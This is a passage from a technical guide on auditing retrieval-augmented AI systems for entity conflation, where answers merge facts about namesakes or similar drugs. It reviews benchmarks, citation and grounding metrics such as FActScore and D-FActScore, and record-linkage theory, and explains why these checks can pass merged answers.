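Here y is the model's response and m is the number of namesakes with a correct answer. R is the share of the words in a reference text that also appear in the response, excluding common words such as "to". For the entity, R also excludes words in the shared name, so "Felix" and "Joseph R." count for the two senators but "Grundy" doesn't. Llama2-7b's merged response contains both sets of dates, so its recall of the answers alone is perfect. But it contains neither first name, so both products and the EAR are 0. Mistral's response scores 1 for Felix and 0 for Joseph, so its EAR is 0.5. GPT-4's response has an EAR of 1.

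The formula would also wrongly give a score of 1 to a response that swapped Felix's and Joseph's dates, because the response would contain all the right words. Lee and colleagues saw no such swap in the 600 outputs they inspected, but an auditor who uses the formula should still check for swaps.

They tested five models with three sets of passages. "Gold only" contains just the passages with the answers, "gold + retrieved" adds search results until there are five passages, and "retrieved only" uses five search results. The table also shows gold-only results for prompts that included two worked examples, each a question about a shared name with a complete answer. GPT-4 answered 500 questions and the other models 7,220.

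| Model | EAR, gold only | EAR, gold + retrieved | EAR, retrieved only | Complete answers, without → with examples | Merged answers, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 0.372 | 0.356 | 0.242 | 26.9% → 20.3% | 21.0% → 21.7% |
| Mistral-7b | 0.465 | 0.392 | 0.294 | 32.8% → 43.5% | 18.9% → 18.9% |
| Llama2-13b | 0.244 | 0.219 | 0.166 | 12.9% → 21.5% | 23.0% → 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.167 | 7.0% → 10.1% | 20.2% → 18.6% |
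| GPT-4 | 0.473 | 0.358 | 0.265 | 38.9% → 58.6% | 21.0% → 12.8% |

Adding search results to the gold passages lowered every model's score, so extra text does some harm even when no gold passage is missing. Scores were low in the retrieved-only setting because the search found an average of only 1.2 gold passages.

The worked examples raised GPT-4's EAR from 0.473 to 0.647, and GPT-4 was the only model that merged entities much less often. Mistral also improved, but mainly by giving complete answers in place of partial ones, and its share of merged answers did not change. An auditor who is told that a new prompt has improved recall should therefore also ask for the number of merges.

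Without the examples, every model merged entities in roughly one answer in five. Every question was ambiguous by design, while a real user will often ask about "Joseph R. Grundy" or mention the 1930s, so this rate doesn't estimate how often a product will merge people. The category is also a little too wide, because it includes any answer that fits none of the other four, such as one that names one senator and leaves the other's dates unlabelled. The automatic sorting did agree well with a human's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The models were not making things up, since at least 84% of the words in their answers came from the passages in every setting.

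*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar benchmark, WhoQA, with 5,152 questions about a property that namesakes each have, such as an occupation. One asks for the occupation of George Washington, who may be the first US president, an inventor or a jazz trombonist. Given a passage about one person at a time, all 11 models answered at least 91.8% of questions correctly. When they were given passages about all the namesakes together, accuracy ranged from 9.9% for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 to 83.8% for the largest Llama 3 model. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 36.0%, but rose to 58.9% when the prompt warned of conflicting passages and included examples.

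These falls are weak evidence of merging. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every namesake's answer, so the second task is harder to begin with. A model can fail it by declining to answer, or by describing the president and leaving out the trombonist. Pham and colleagues read some of the responses that missed every answer and found that GPT-3.5 had declined to answer in 99% of its cases, often saying that several people had the name and asking which one the user meant. That safe response counts as a failure, while a response that gave all three occupations to one George Washington would pass.

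The models tested in both benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), a successor, updates the evidence only slightly, with 1,000 AmbigDocs questions run on three models released in 2024. With all the passages in one prompt, Llama 3.3-70B gave all the correct answers for 54.2% of questions, GPT-4o-mini for 51.5% and Qwen2.5-72B for 41.2%. Giving each passage to a separate copy of the model, letting the copies debate and having another copy combine their answers raised the scores to 58.2%, 63.0% and 52.7%, respectively. But the scoring has no category for merged answers, and Llama2-7b's sentence about Senator Grundy would count as a success because it contains both sets of dates. None of the three benchmarks gives a merge rate for a model released in 2025 or 2026, so an auditor of a current system has to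 measure its merge rate.

A merge at this stage shows up when the passages in the prompt are clearly about different people but the answer treats them as one. Rerunning the exact prompt tests the generator alone, without the index or the search. If the merge keeps recurring, the auditor can send the same prompt to another model or add worked examples like those in AmbigDocs.

### Agents that follow the wrong person

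A search agent works in several steps, using the results of one search to write the next query. If it misidentifies an entity, the error can affect every later step, and later conversations too if the agent saves it to long-term memory.

*Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. Frederick Douglass published it, and the expected answer is his wife Helen Pitts Douglass, though his first wife, Anna Murray, would be an equally good answer. An agent might instead mistake William Cooper Nell for the publisher, when by Wei, Huang and colleagues' account he only wrote for the newspaper, and use its remaining searches to look up Nell's marriage. Each later passage could be accurate and relevant to its query, and the agent could cite a real source for the wrong marriage.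 As with Keene and Hall, a check for namesakes would miss the error.

To find where two entities were merged, the auditor should look at each new name that enters the queries and read the passage that introduced it. If that passage says Nell wrote for the paper, the error happened when the agent took him for the publisher. To test this, the auditor can replace Nell's name with Douglass's at that point and let the agent continue with the same search tool. If the agent now finds the right answer, the wrong identification caused the failure, not the search tool.

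An experiment by Wei and colleagues relies on the same reasoning. They gave an agent a running list of the sub-questions it still had to answer, without changing its search tool, its documents or its model, GPT-4o-mini. Any passage the agent now retrieved but had missed before must already have been retrievable. If it still missed a passage, that would not show the passage was unretrievable, since another query might have found it. On 1,000 questions that each needed several documents, the number of wrong answers with a required passage missing fell from 382 to 234, and from 383 to 274 with a different embedding model.

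But the total number of wrong answers hardly changed, falling from 551 to 533 in the first comparison and from 577 to 572 in the second. The agent now found more of the evidence but more often gave up, misread it or decided too early that a sub-question was settled. The counts also include every way the agent can lose track during a search, such as forgetting sub-questions or repeating queries, so they do not show how many failures began with choosing the wrong person.

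Failures can also start late. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight models and marked the earliest decision that established each failure. In 45.9% of runs, that decision came in the final third, so an auditor who checks only the first identification will miss a lot. The paper also assigned each run one of six causes, most often "candidate mismanagement" (27.2%). "Entity-relation misbinding" sounds closest to conflation, but choosing the wrong person could plausibly fall under either heading. A single annotator labelled each run, so the labels for borderline cases may be unreliable.

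The runs averaged 73 messages, which makes automatic help attractive. With GPT-5.5, the tool that Liang and colleagues built placed the critical decision within the accepted range in 58.7% of runs, and correctly identified the location, cause and repair in 32.3%. The tool can help a person decide where to look, but they still have to read the run. When Liang and colleagues resumed one model's failed runs on a further benchmark using the tool's suggested repairs, 17.4% succeeded. This supports correcting a run at the suspected step and letting it continue.

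### Adding namesakes one passage at a time

An auditor can combine these tests into one procedure for an answer that is already wrong. Suppose a user wanted the swimmer Dick Hanley and got the merged biography.

1. Ask the original question 20 times with the original passages and count the merges. This gives a rate to compare with the later steps.
2. Ask it 20 times with only the swimmer's passages.
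3. Add one passage about the coach and ask another 20 times, changing the order of the passages between runs. Then add a second coach passage, and a third.
4. At each of these steps, do a parallel set of runs with unrelated passages of the same length in place of the coach's. The AmbigDocs results show that extra text can hurt by itself, and this comparison separates that effect from the effect of a namesake.
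5. Repeat the step where merges first appear, once with titles and identifiers on every passage and once without them.

Suppose the model merges the men in 0 of 20 runs with the swimmer's passages, 1 of 20 with an unrelated passage added, and 8 of 20 with a coach passage added. Then the coach passage very probably triggers the merge. Zero merges in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so testing for a rare merge takes many more runs.

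Published experiments have done parts of this. When Lee and colleagues gave their models one gold passage at a time, the responses contained 77% to 86% of the words in the correct answer, compared with 39% to 63% when the models saw all the gold passages and had to give every answer. Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two correct answers, kept one passage for the first answer and raised the number for the second from one to three. When all the passages were in one prompt, performance fell by up to 8%, which they attributed to the model favouring the better-documented answer and dropping the other. Neither experiment counted merges at each step.

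The second result suggests that as the number of coach passages grows, the model may stop merging the two men and write about the coach alone. The merge rate would then fall without the answers improving, so the auditor should count answers about the wrong man separately.

| When merges first appear | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| With only the right entity's passages | A chunk or graph node already mixes two entities, or the model is adding facts from its training | Compare the stored text with the full documents; ask the question with no passages |
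| Equally often with unrelated passages | The model handles longer input badly | Try fewer passages |
| With one namesake passage, but only when labels are missing | The index has lost the words that identify the subject | Add titles and identifiers to the chunks |
| With one namesake passage, even with labels | The model merges passages it could tell apart | Try worked examples or another model |
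| Only with several namesake passages | The search returns too many passages about other people | Count the entities in the search logs |
| Never, although the original question still produces merges | The cause lies in something the test left out, such as an earlier search | Replay the full run and correct one step at a time |

When a merge begins with a labelled passage about a namesake, both the search and the model contributed, and changing either might have prevented it. If users only ask about one known person, restricting the search is probably the easier fix. A product that has to compare the two Hanleys needs passages about both, so its model has to be able to distinguish between them.

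## Testing what citation and grounding checks guarantee

The tests in the previous section start from an answer already known to be wrong. To find such answers, most operators rely on automatic checks, and they may give an auditor a few percentages with labels like "citation recall" or "faithfulness". A biography like the Hanley one could score 100% on nearly all of these checks.

### Exact quotations

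The simplest check compares a quotation with the cited document. *PRIME* (2026), a method for making AI agents back up their conclusions with evidence, requires the agent to read the source and quote at least eight characters of it exactly. In one set of runs, the software rejected 72 of 370 quotations, all because their wording differed from the source. *SentryLine* (2026), which answers questions about cancer care from clinical guidelines, also looks up every cited document in its index. If the document isn't there, the user sees a warning instead of a link.

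Such checks can expose invented sources, like those Starbuck alleges, but not the Hanley merge, because both of its sources are real.

A genuine quotation may also fail to support its claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In one case, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation it attached included the aspirin recommendation without a starting week.

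Zhang and colleagues then had a language model search the guideline sections that Opus had read. It found full support for enough of the remaining claims to raise the total to 85.1%, so Opus had mostly quoted too little rather than made things up. The strict check would flag roughly six in ten of Opus's claims, and an operator would have trouble finding a handful of merges among them.

### Support for each sentence

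Chiang and Lee define citation recall by scoring each sentence in an answer 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited text supports it, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average of these scores. An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, usually scores the sentences.

Chiang and Lee argue that a biography that merges namesakes can have high citation recall, but they did not observe this in their own experiment. Recall was fairly low for every model, ranging from 55% for Vicuna-7b to 73% for Llama-2-70b-chat. Lower recall did not indicate more merging either. ChatGPT, which was best at keeping namesakes apart, had a recall of 57%. Tulu-v2-13b, an open model, merged them more often but had a recall of 69%, so an auditor comparing the two by recall would have wrongly chosen it over ChatGPT.

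Newer scoring methods still test the same relation. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge support, giving it only the question, one claim and the claim's quotations. Its verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81). But it could record only four kinds of shortfall: an unsupported addition, an overstated recommendation, too broad a population, and an association turned into a cause. None of these covers a quotation about the wrong subject. The model might still reject such a claim, but it would record the problem under another heading, and the auditor would not learn that the answer had confused one entity with another.

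### Support for each atomic claim

A sentence may contain several facts, some true and some false. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore splits an answer into atomic claims and checks each one against a whole knowledge source, such as Wikipedia:

FActScore(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ [C supports a]

Here y is the answer, A is its set of atomic claims, |A| is the number of claims, and C is the knowledge source. The sum runs over every claim a in A, and the bracketed term equals 1 if C supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. An answer with 20 claims, 19 of which have support somewhere in Wikipedia, scores 0.95.

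*SentryLine* includes a step that compares each claim with all the retrieved passages and ignores the answer's own citations. This prevents a plausible but fabricated citation from helping a claim pass. It also means that any retrieved passage can support a claim about one patient or drug, even if the passage is about another. A separate step opens each cited page to confirm the claim there, but an answer that merges different entities would still pass if every sentence cited the right page.

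### Use of the cited passage

A model may generate an answer from what it learned in training and then look for a document to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the claim. *Orbit AI* uses "faithful" less strictly, requiring only that the available evidence supports the answer. An auditor given a faithfulness score should find out which of the two it measures.

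Wallat and colleagues tested for unfaithful citations by adding words to irrelevant passages. They gave Command-R+, a model trained to cite its sources, 1,444 questions that people had typed into a search engine. One question was who played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. The model answered "Carl Weathers", with citations. The researchers then added only the name "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, put that passage among the search results and asked again. The model gave the same answer but also cited the Nixon passage.

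When the answer stayed the same, the model cited a random document with planted words in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for documents it had judged relevant but had not cited before, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. Wallat and colleagues treat these citations as after-the-fact justifications. The higher figures come from documents on related topics, so the random documents give cleaner evidence. All the results concern one model. The result is still worrying for anyone dealing with namesakes, because a matching name was sometimes enough for the model to cite a document.

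van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible reason inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other to see which parts changed its decision to cite. One important part was the model's representation of a name in the question that had already appeared in the document, such as "Uganda". Altering it could restore or remove the citation, even though the wording of the question was identical in both runs. The representation of the answer itself mattered less than they had expected. They conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. Their irrelevant documents did not involve namesakes, but a model that works this way would presumably be ready to cite either Hanley.

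*The Hallucination Dependence Index* measures how much of a model's invention disappears when evidence is added to an otherwise identical prompt. It was designed because two models can both have 87% of their claims supported and still differ in clinical safety. *GroundEval* (2026) compares the tools an agent used with the agent's own account of each step, to find plausible answers that rest on invalid evidence.

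Even a perfect test of whether a model used its sources would not rule out conflation. Llama could have relied on both Hanley articles. Merging retrieved passages normally requires the model to use them, so a high score for use is not evidence against conflation.

### The missing premise

All these checks depend on the inference that a passage supports an answer if both contain "N did F". This only follows if N refers to the same entity in both texts. Otherwise, the inference makes the mistake that logic textbooks call equivocation, where a word changes its meaning between the premise and the conclusion.

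"Dick Hanley died in 1970" is true in the article about the coach. In the biography Llama wrote, the sentence follows a birth in 1936, so a reader takes it to be about the swimmer born that year, and it is false of him.

The same point can be put in terms of the whole answer. If F means "was born in 1936" and G means "died in 1970", and x ranges over people called Dick Hanley, then FActScore can establish

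∃x F(x) and ∃x G(x)

which means that some Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and some Dick Hanley died in 1970. A reader of the biography comes to believe

∃x (F(x) and G(x))

which means that one Dick Hanley did both. The second statement does not follow from the first, however carefully the checker verifies F and G.

Splitting an answer into atomic claims makes entity conflation harder to notice. To check "He died in 1970", the software has to replace "he" with a name, which gives "Dick Hanley died in 1970". The other facts in the paragraph would have shown that the sentence was meant to be about a swimmer, but the split separates them from the claim.

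A check for contradictions would catch some merges, such as one that gives a man two birth dates, but it would miss many others. Nothing in the merged John Hemming biography looks impossible, because a historian of the Incas could have a degree in physics.

A grounding check can also miss a substitution between two drugs with different names if the claim doesn't name the drug. Suppose a doctor asks whether drug X works for a disease, and the model replies, "A trial found that 40% of patients improved," citing a trial of drug Y. The trial report supports that sentence word for word. If the model had written "40% of patients on drug X improved", a competent entailment model should flag it. Auditors should therefore look hardest at claims that don't name their subject.

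### What the original definition of attribution requires

It would be unfair to blame the whole idea of checking answers against sources. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave a formal definition that takes context into account. A sentence in an answer is attributable to a source if it meets these conditions:

1. The system provides the source along with the sentence.
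2. The meaning of the sentence is clear in its context, which consists of the time and the preceding conversation.
3. The sentence can be paraphrased as a standalone statement that is true in exactly the same circumstances.
4. A typical listener would agree with "According to the source," followed by that paraphrase.

For example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "He was 25 years old." The paraphrase is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." Annotators compare that statement with the source.

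Taken strictly, this definition excludes the Hanley merge. The biography introduces a man born in 1936 before it gives the death date, so a paraphrase with the same meaning has to include the birth year, as in "Dick Hanley, who was born in 1936, died in 1970". No article about the coach supports that sentence.

The annotators' instructions likewise treat an answer as not fully attributable if misleading wording or missing context misrepresents the source. They also suggest a journalist's test, which is to ask whether the source's author would accept the answer as an accurate account of it. Whoever wrote the article on the coach would surely not accept a biography that gives his birth year as 1936.

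Rashkin and colleagues illustrate the paraphrase with examples that only replace a pronoun with a name. A name is enough to identify George Harrison of the Beatles, but not Dick Hanley. A person or program that copied the examples would write "Dick Hanley died in 1970" and pass it. This paraphrase fails the definition's own standard, because a reader couldn't tell which Hanley died.

Three details of the method also matter for an audit:

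- The context includes only what comes before a sentence. In a merged biography, the opening sentence can pass while a later one fails, so the test can detect the merge but may blame the facts about the person the user wanted. If the user's question identifies the person, it counts as context and settles which facts are wrong.
- In the experiments, each answer had one source, namely a document, a news article or a table. The results therefore don't show how well annotators would detect a merge of several people's pages.
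- Annotators could flag a source that was too short to make clear what it referred to, and flagged items did not count towards the score. In a retrieval-grounded system, those are often the chunks that have lost their subject. An auditor should report them separately and not drop them.

So the fault lies mainly in the automated versions of the "according to" test, which lose the context. Wallat and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis by distinguishing a statement, meaning the words that carry the citation, from the underlying claim. In an answer about the world's biggest penguin, the cited statement might be just "tallest", while the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest in the world. They argue that a citation should connect the claim to a document, but in practice it connects the statement. The statements that Command-R+ cited had a median length of only four tokens (words or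 pieces of words), which leaves little room to say who the claim is about.

### Checking claims against one entity at a time

Chiang and Lee restored some of the missing context in an automated metric, D-FActScore. It works in three steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, as FActScore does.
2. Put claims in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge might think they are about the same individual.
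3. For each group, find the real entity that fits the claims best, and check the whole group against that entity's information alone.

The formula is:

D-FActScore(y) = (1/|A|) × Σᵢ Σ [Cᵢ supports a]

The inner sum runs over the claims in group i, and the outer sum runs over all the groups. Cᵢ is the part of the knowledge source about the entity chosen for group i. In this study, Cᵢ was one Wikipedia page, and the chosen entity was the one whose page supported the largest share of the group's claims.

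Suppose a merged biography contains ten claims. Six are true only of the swimmer, three are true only of the coach, and one, that he was American, is true of both. The FActScore is 10/10. For D-FActScore, all ten claims form one group because a reader would think they were about one man. The swimmer's page supports seven of them and the coach's supports four, so the group is scored against the swimmer's page and the D-FActScore is 7/10. If the model had written two clearly separate biographies, the claims would form two groups and the D-FActScore would be 10/10.

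Chiang and Lee hired three freelance fact-checkers to score 300 of the biographies described earlier, 100 from each of three models. The fact-checkers first counted the people in each paragraph without looking anything up. They then linked each person to a Wikipedia page and checked the claims, about 21 per paragraph, against that page. The last column of the table gives the automatic scores for the same paragraphs.

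| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | People a reader would find | Entities described | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 96.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 86.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 88.5 |

FActScore ranks Llama above Tulu, and D-FActScore reverses the order. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama copying sentences from the retrieved passages, which earns a high FActScore no matter whom the sentences are about. Tulu copied less but was better at telling people apart. The three models tested are from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the reversal still shows that an operator who picks a model by FActScore can end up with the one that merges more people.

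The drop from FActScore to D-FActScore counts claims, not merged biographies, so a biography with 19 correct facts and one conviction belonging to a namesake would still score 95% on D-FActScore. The drop probably also includes some true claims about the right person. A human annotator could accept a claim for FActScore if any Wikipedia page supported it, but for D-FActScore the linked page had to support it. A fact about the coach that appears only on his team's page would therefore lower D-FActScore without any merge.

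In the automatic version, GPT-3.5 split and grouped the claims, and ChatGPT verified them. The system chose each entity from those in the five retrieved passages, because comparing a group with every Wikipedia page was impractical. It ranked the three models in the same D-FActScore order as the annotators, but its scores were too high. Llama's score fell by 16.4 points from FActScore to D-FActScore in the human evaluation, but by only 8.9 in the automatic one. Tulu also scored slightly higher than Llama on the automatic FActScore for these paragraphs, 95.8 to 95.3, so the reversal appears only in the human scores.

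Human and automatic D-FActScores agreed less on individual paragraphs than on the ranking. Their correlation was 0.75 over all 300 paragraphs but 0.51 for the ones ChatGPT wrote, partly because ChatGPT's scores were bunched near the top. Replacing GPT-3.5 with ChatGPT in the splitting and grouping steps lowered ChatGPT's score from 96.3 to 92.8. An auditor could use such a tool to compare systems, with the same grader throughout, but shouldn't trust it to show that a particular answer is accurate. The human scores are also imperfect, since two annotators who checked the same paragraphs agreed on only 74% to 85% of the claims, depending on the model.

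D-FActScore also needs a knowledge source that is already divided by entity. Wikipedia gives each Hanley his own page, but ordinary collections rarely do this. Chiang and Lee give the example of a PhD student with no Wikipedia page. To check a biography of that student, someone first has to work out which of several academic profiles belongs with which LinkedIn page. This is record linkage, the same problem the audit is about, and it has to be solved before the metric can be used.

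### Deceptive grounding in answers about drugs

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Deceptive Grounding* (2026), which studied substitution, where a clinical answer presents evidence about one drug as evidence about the drug in the question. Such an answer can be free of invented facts, cite real documents and get nearly perfect faithfulness scores. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, who wrote the paper, call this deceptive grounding, though the term doesn't mean that the model intends to deceive.

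Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that varied several conditions in a controlled way. Under the conditions most likely to cause the error, between 8% and 87% of answers contained it, depending on the model. Medical and biomedical models had rates of up to 86.7%, and the researchers conclude that specialist training amplifies the failure. This is among the study's most practical findings, because an operator might well assume that a medical model is safer. Some medical models may still do better than some general ones, so a buyer should ask for results on the particular model, preferably alongside those of the general model it was built from.

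The benchmark was designed to provoke errors, so its error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. To measure errors there, Caruzzo and colleagues examined a deployed system on 740 drug-disease pairs. They found deceptive grounding in 7.8% of the pairs (about 58) and in 13.6% of those involving recently approved drugs. The rate is probably higher for new drugs because few documents about them exist, so the search returns more about older, related drugs. These rates come from one system, but they are the best evidence so far that entity conflation is not limited to old models and deliberately ambiguous names.

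Caruzzo and colleagues also removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. Misattribution disappeared, and all the remaining failures were inventions. This is good evidence that the misattributed claims came from the retrieved text. It also shows that removing the evidence does not solve the problem, because the models then invented claims in its place.

Some of those inventions may be conflations from memory. Mo and colleagues examined 70 responses in which models had treated an invented drug as real. In 79% of them, at least some of the content could be traced to real drugs. The model had often mistaken the invented name for another name of a real drug and given it that drug's properties. If something similar happened after the evidence was removed, the answer would still state a fact about the wrong drug, but there would be no passage to trace it to.

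The proposed remedy is an entity-attribution check against the drug in the question. By human judgement, 97.0% of what it flagged was a real misattribution (precision), and it found 98.7% of all misattributions (recall). The human-judged sample was weighted to represent the full set of answers.

Precision depends on how common the error is. Suppose the check performs this well on 10,000 answers, of which 780 (7.8%) are misattributed. It catches 770 and wrongly flags about 24 others. If a better search then reduces the misattributed answers to 50, the check catches 49 but still wrongly flags about 26, and its precision drops to about 66%. A reviewer will find that about a third of its flags are false, even though the check judges individual answers as accurately as before.

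The operator's response to an alarm also matters. *EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts clinical trial results into tables, uses a verifier that works out its own answer from the cited pages and compares it with the proposed value. When the system automatically dropped values that the verifier could not reproduce, 53% of the dropped values were correct. The verifier's readings also made slightly more table cells wrong than they corrected (0.34% against 0.26%). Values that the verifier cannot reproduce could instead stay in the table, marked for a person to review. The task is too different for these results to cast doubt on the 97.0% figure, but they are a good reason to test a checker locally before letting it delete anything.

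### Earlier checks and the problem of namesakes

In 2024, D-FActScore did a form of entity-attribution verification by requiring all the claims about one apparent person to fit one real person. Caruzzo and colleagues write that no existing framework implements such verification, which is too strong if they mean every method that ties evidence to an entity.

An audit of a system that answers questions about people needs both checks, because they miss different errors. Suppose a user asks about Dick Hanley the swimmer and gets an accurate biography of Dick Hanley the coach. D-FActScore gives the answer a perfect score because all the claims fit a single entity, but an entity-attribution check should reject it. Now suppose the user asks only for "Dick Hanley" and gets the merged biography. The D-FActScore falls, but the entity-attribution check has no definite person to compare the evidence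 with.

Some other recent work includes parts of the idea:

- *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026) counts a claim as supported only if its subject, relation and object appear together in the retrieved part of a graph. A claim about drug X would then fail if the graph contained the fact only for drug Y. But if the graph had already merged the two drugs into one node, the claim would pass.
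- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, score answers about drugs partly by whether the source matches a reference source. This could catch an answer based on the wrong drug's label, though only for test questions with a known source.
- *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark built on hospital discharge summaries, includes wrong options that assign a correct clinical fact to the wrong admission. It tests whether a model can reject a close relative of conflation, in which the patient is right but the hospital stay is wrong.

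The claim of novelty is more plausible for the automatic scores that operators commonly run on finished answers, because neither citation recall nor FActScore includes such a test.

There is less reason to think that the check would be as accurate on namesakes, because it relies heavily on drug names. A passage about drug Y usually names drug Y, so a checker can see that it isn't about X. Brand names and combined products like the clindamycin-tretinoin label are harder. *PRIME* relies on names in a similar way when it handles software security warnings. Among other conditions, it requires the text to name the affected package, by its registered name or a distinctive part of it. This works because a registered name normally identifies one package, but the same rule would accept either Hanley article.

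When a claim is about a person, the checker may be given the question "When did the swimmer Dick Hanley die?" and a passage that reads only "Hanley died on December 16, 1970." The passage does not show which Hanley it describes. A more capable model would not help without the article's title, a birth year or some other identifying detail. The right output is "cannot tell", and a check that allows only yes or no forces a guess.

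An auditor can measure this by running the check on pairs of passages whose subjects are known, some pairs about the same person and others about different people with the same name. AmbigDocs, the collection of questions about shared names, is a convenient source. The test should include passages with and without titles to show how much the check depends on titles. Until someone tests a given check this way, the 97.0% and 98.7% results apply only to drugs.

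### What a reader can notice

Operators often present citations as the last safeguard, but how well they work depends on what they show the reader. Zhang and colleagues favour short quotations beside each claim, so that a busy clinician can verify an answer without opening the document. These quotations help readers catch exaggerated claims, but they may make conflation harder to detect. The quotation "died on December 16, 1970" matches the sentence in the Hanley biography but leaves out everything that would show the reader it is about a coach.

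A link to the full article gives readers a better chance of noticing the conflation, because the title and opening lines identify a football coach. SentryLine's design is somewhere in between, since it opens the guideline with the supporting passage highlighted and the surrounding page visible.

Substitutions are harder to catch between groups of people with similar descriptions than between entities with different names, such as Moderna and Entegris. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, found that searches about trans men sometimes seemed to return information about trans patients who were assigned male at birth. The word "male" fits both groups, so a reader who opened the source would need to check which patients it described.

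The same study shows that an answer can mislead even when each line is accurate. When Wong and colleagues searched for the names of 13 disputed medical conditions, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity always mentioned the dispute. When they asked for the symptoms instead, only 56% of the AI Overviews and 69% of Perplexity's answers did. Readers of the other answers had no hint that there was a dispute to look up. A merged biography has the same effect, because a reader who has never heard of a second Dick Hanley has no reason to look for him.

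### Guarantees after a merge

| Check | What a pass guarantees | Does the guarantee survive a merge? | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | The quoted words are in the cited document | Yes | The words may describe another entity |
| Citation recall | The cited text supports each sentence as worded | Yes | A name may refer to different entities in the answer and the source |
| FActScore | Something in the knowledge source supports each atomic claim | Yes | The claims may not all be true of one entity |
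| Test of whether the model used the passage | The passage affected the answer | Yes | The model may have used a passage about the wrong entity |
| "According to the source" test by people | The source supports the sentence as readers of the answer understand it | No, so a careful annotator rejects the answer | An annotator who restores only the name will pass it |
| D-FActScore | The claims about each apparent person fit one real entity | No, so the score falls | That entity may not be the one the user asked about |
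| Entity-attribution check | The cited evidence applies to the entity in the question | No, so the check flags the answer | Its accuracy is known for drugs, not for namesakes |

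## Deciding whether two passages are about the same entity

An entity-attribution check and D-FActScore both require determining which Dick Hanley a passage describes. This is often unclear because passages leave out details and sometimes get them wrong. Record linkage deals with records that have the same faults, and it can measure how strongly a shared name suggests that two records describe the same entity.

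### How much each detail counts

In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959), Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues used a computer to link 34,138 births registered in British Columbia in 1955 to 114,471 marriages from 1946 to 1955. They wanted to follow families over time to study hereditary disease. The two files had no common identifier, and about 10% of the genuine links for live births contained a discrepancy, such as a misspelt surname. The computer therefore added up evidence from names, initials, birthplaces and ages. Agreement on rare birthplaces, such as Switzerland for the husband and New Zealand for the wife, counted for much more than agreement on British Columbia.

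Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *Theory for Record Linkage*, turned this into a general theory. Software compares two records field by field, for example on name, occupation and birth year. Each field has two probabilities:

- **m** is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to the same entity.
- **u** is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different entities.

*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide for the UK Ministry of Justice's record-linkage software Splink, describes m as largely a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Two records of the same person might give the same date of birth only 98% of the time because of errors, which would make m 0.98. A perfect identifier would have an m of 1 and a u of 0.

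The weight of a field depends on what the comparison finds:

- If the field agrees, the weight is log₂(m/u).
- If it disagrees, the weight is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)).
- If either record lacks the field, the weight is 0.

A weight of 1 doubles the odds of a match, and a weight of −1 halves them. If the fields are independent, the weights simply add up:

log₂(odds of a match) = log₂(prior odds) + sum of the weights

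The prior odds are the odds before anyone has compared a field.

### A name that 40 people share

Suppose a user asks about a woman in a country of 4 million people, 40 of whom have her name, and the retriever finds a passage about someone with that name. Before any comparison, even of names, the odds that a passage about a random inhabitant is about her are roughly 1 in 4 million. Each row of the table adds one invented piece of evidence, except the last, which replaces the row above it.

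| Evidence | Chance if it is her | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | Weight | Odds of a match | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name agrees | 0.95 | 0.00001 | 95,000 | +16.5 | 0.024 | 2.3% |
| Occupation also agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | +6.5 | 2.1 | 68% |
| Birth year also agrees | 0.95 | 1/60 | 57 | +5.8 | 122 | 99.2% |
| Birth year disagrees instead | 0.05 | 59/60 | 0.05 | −4.3 | 0.11 | 9.8% |

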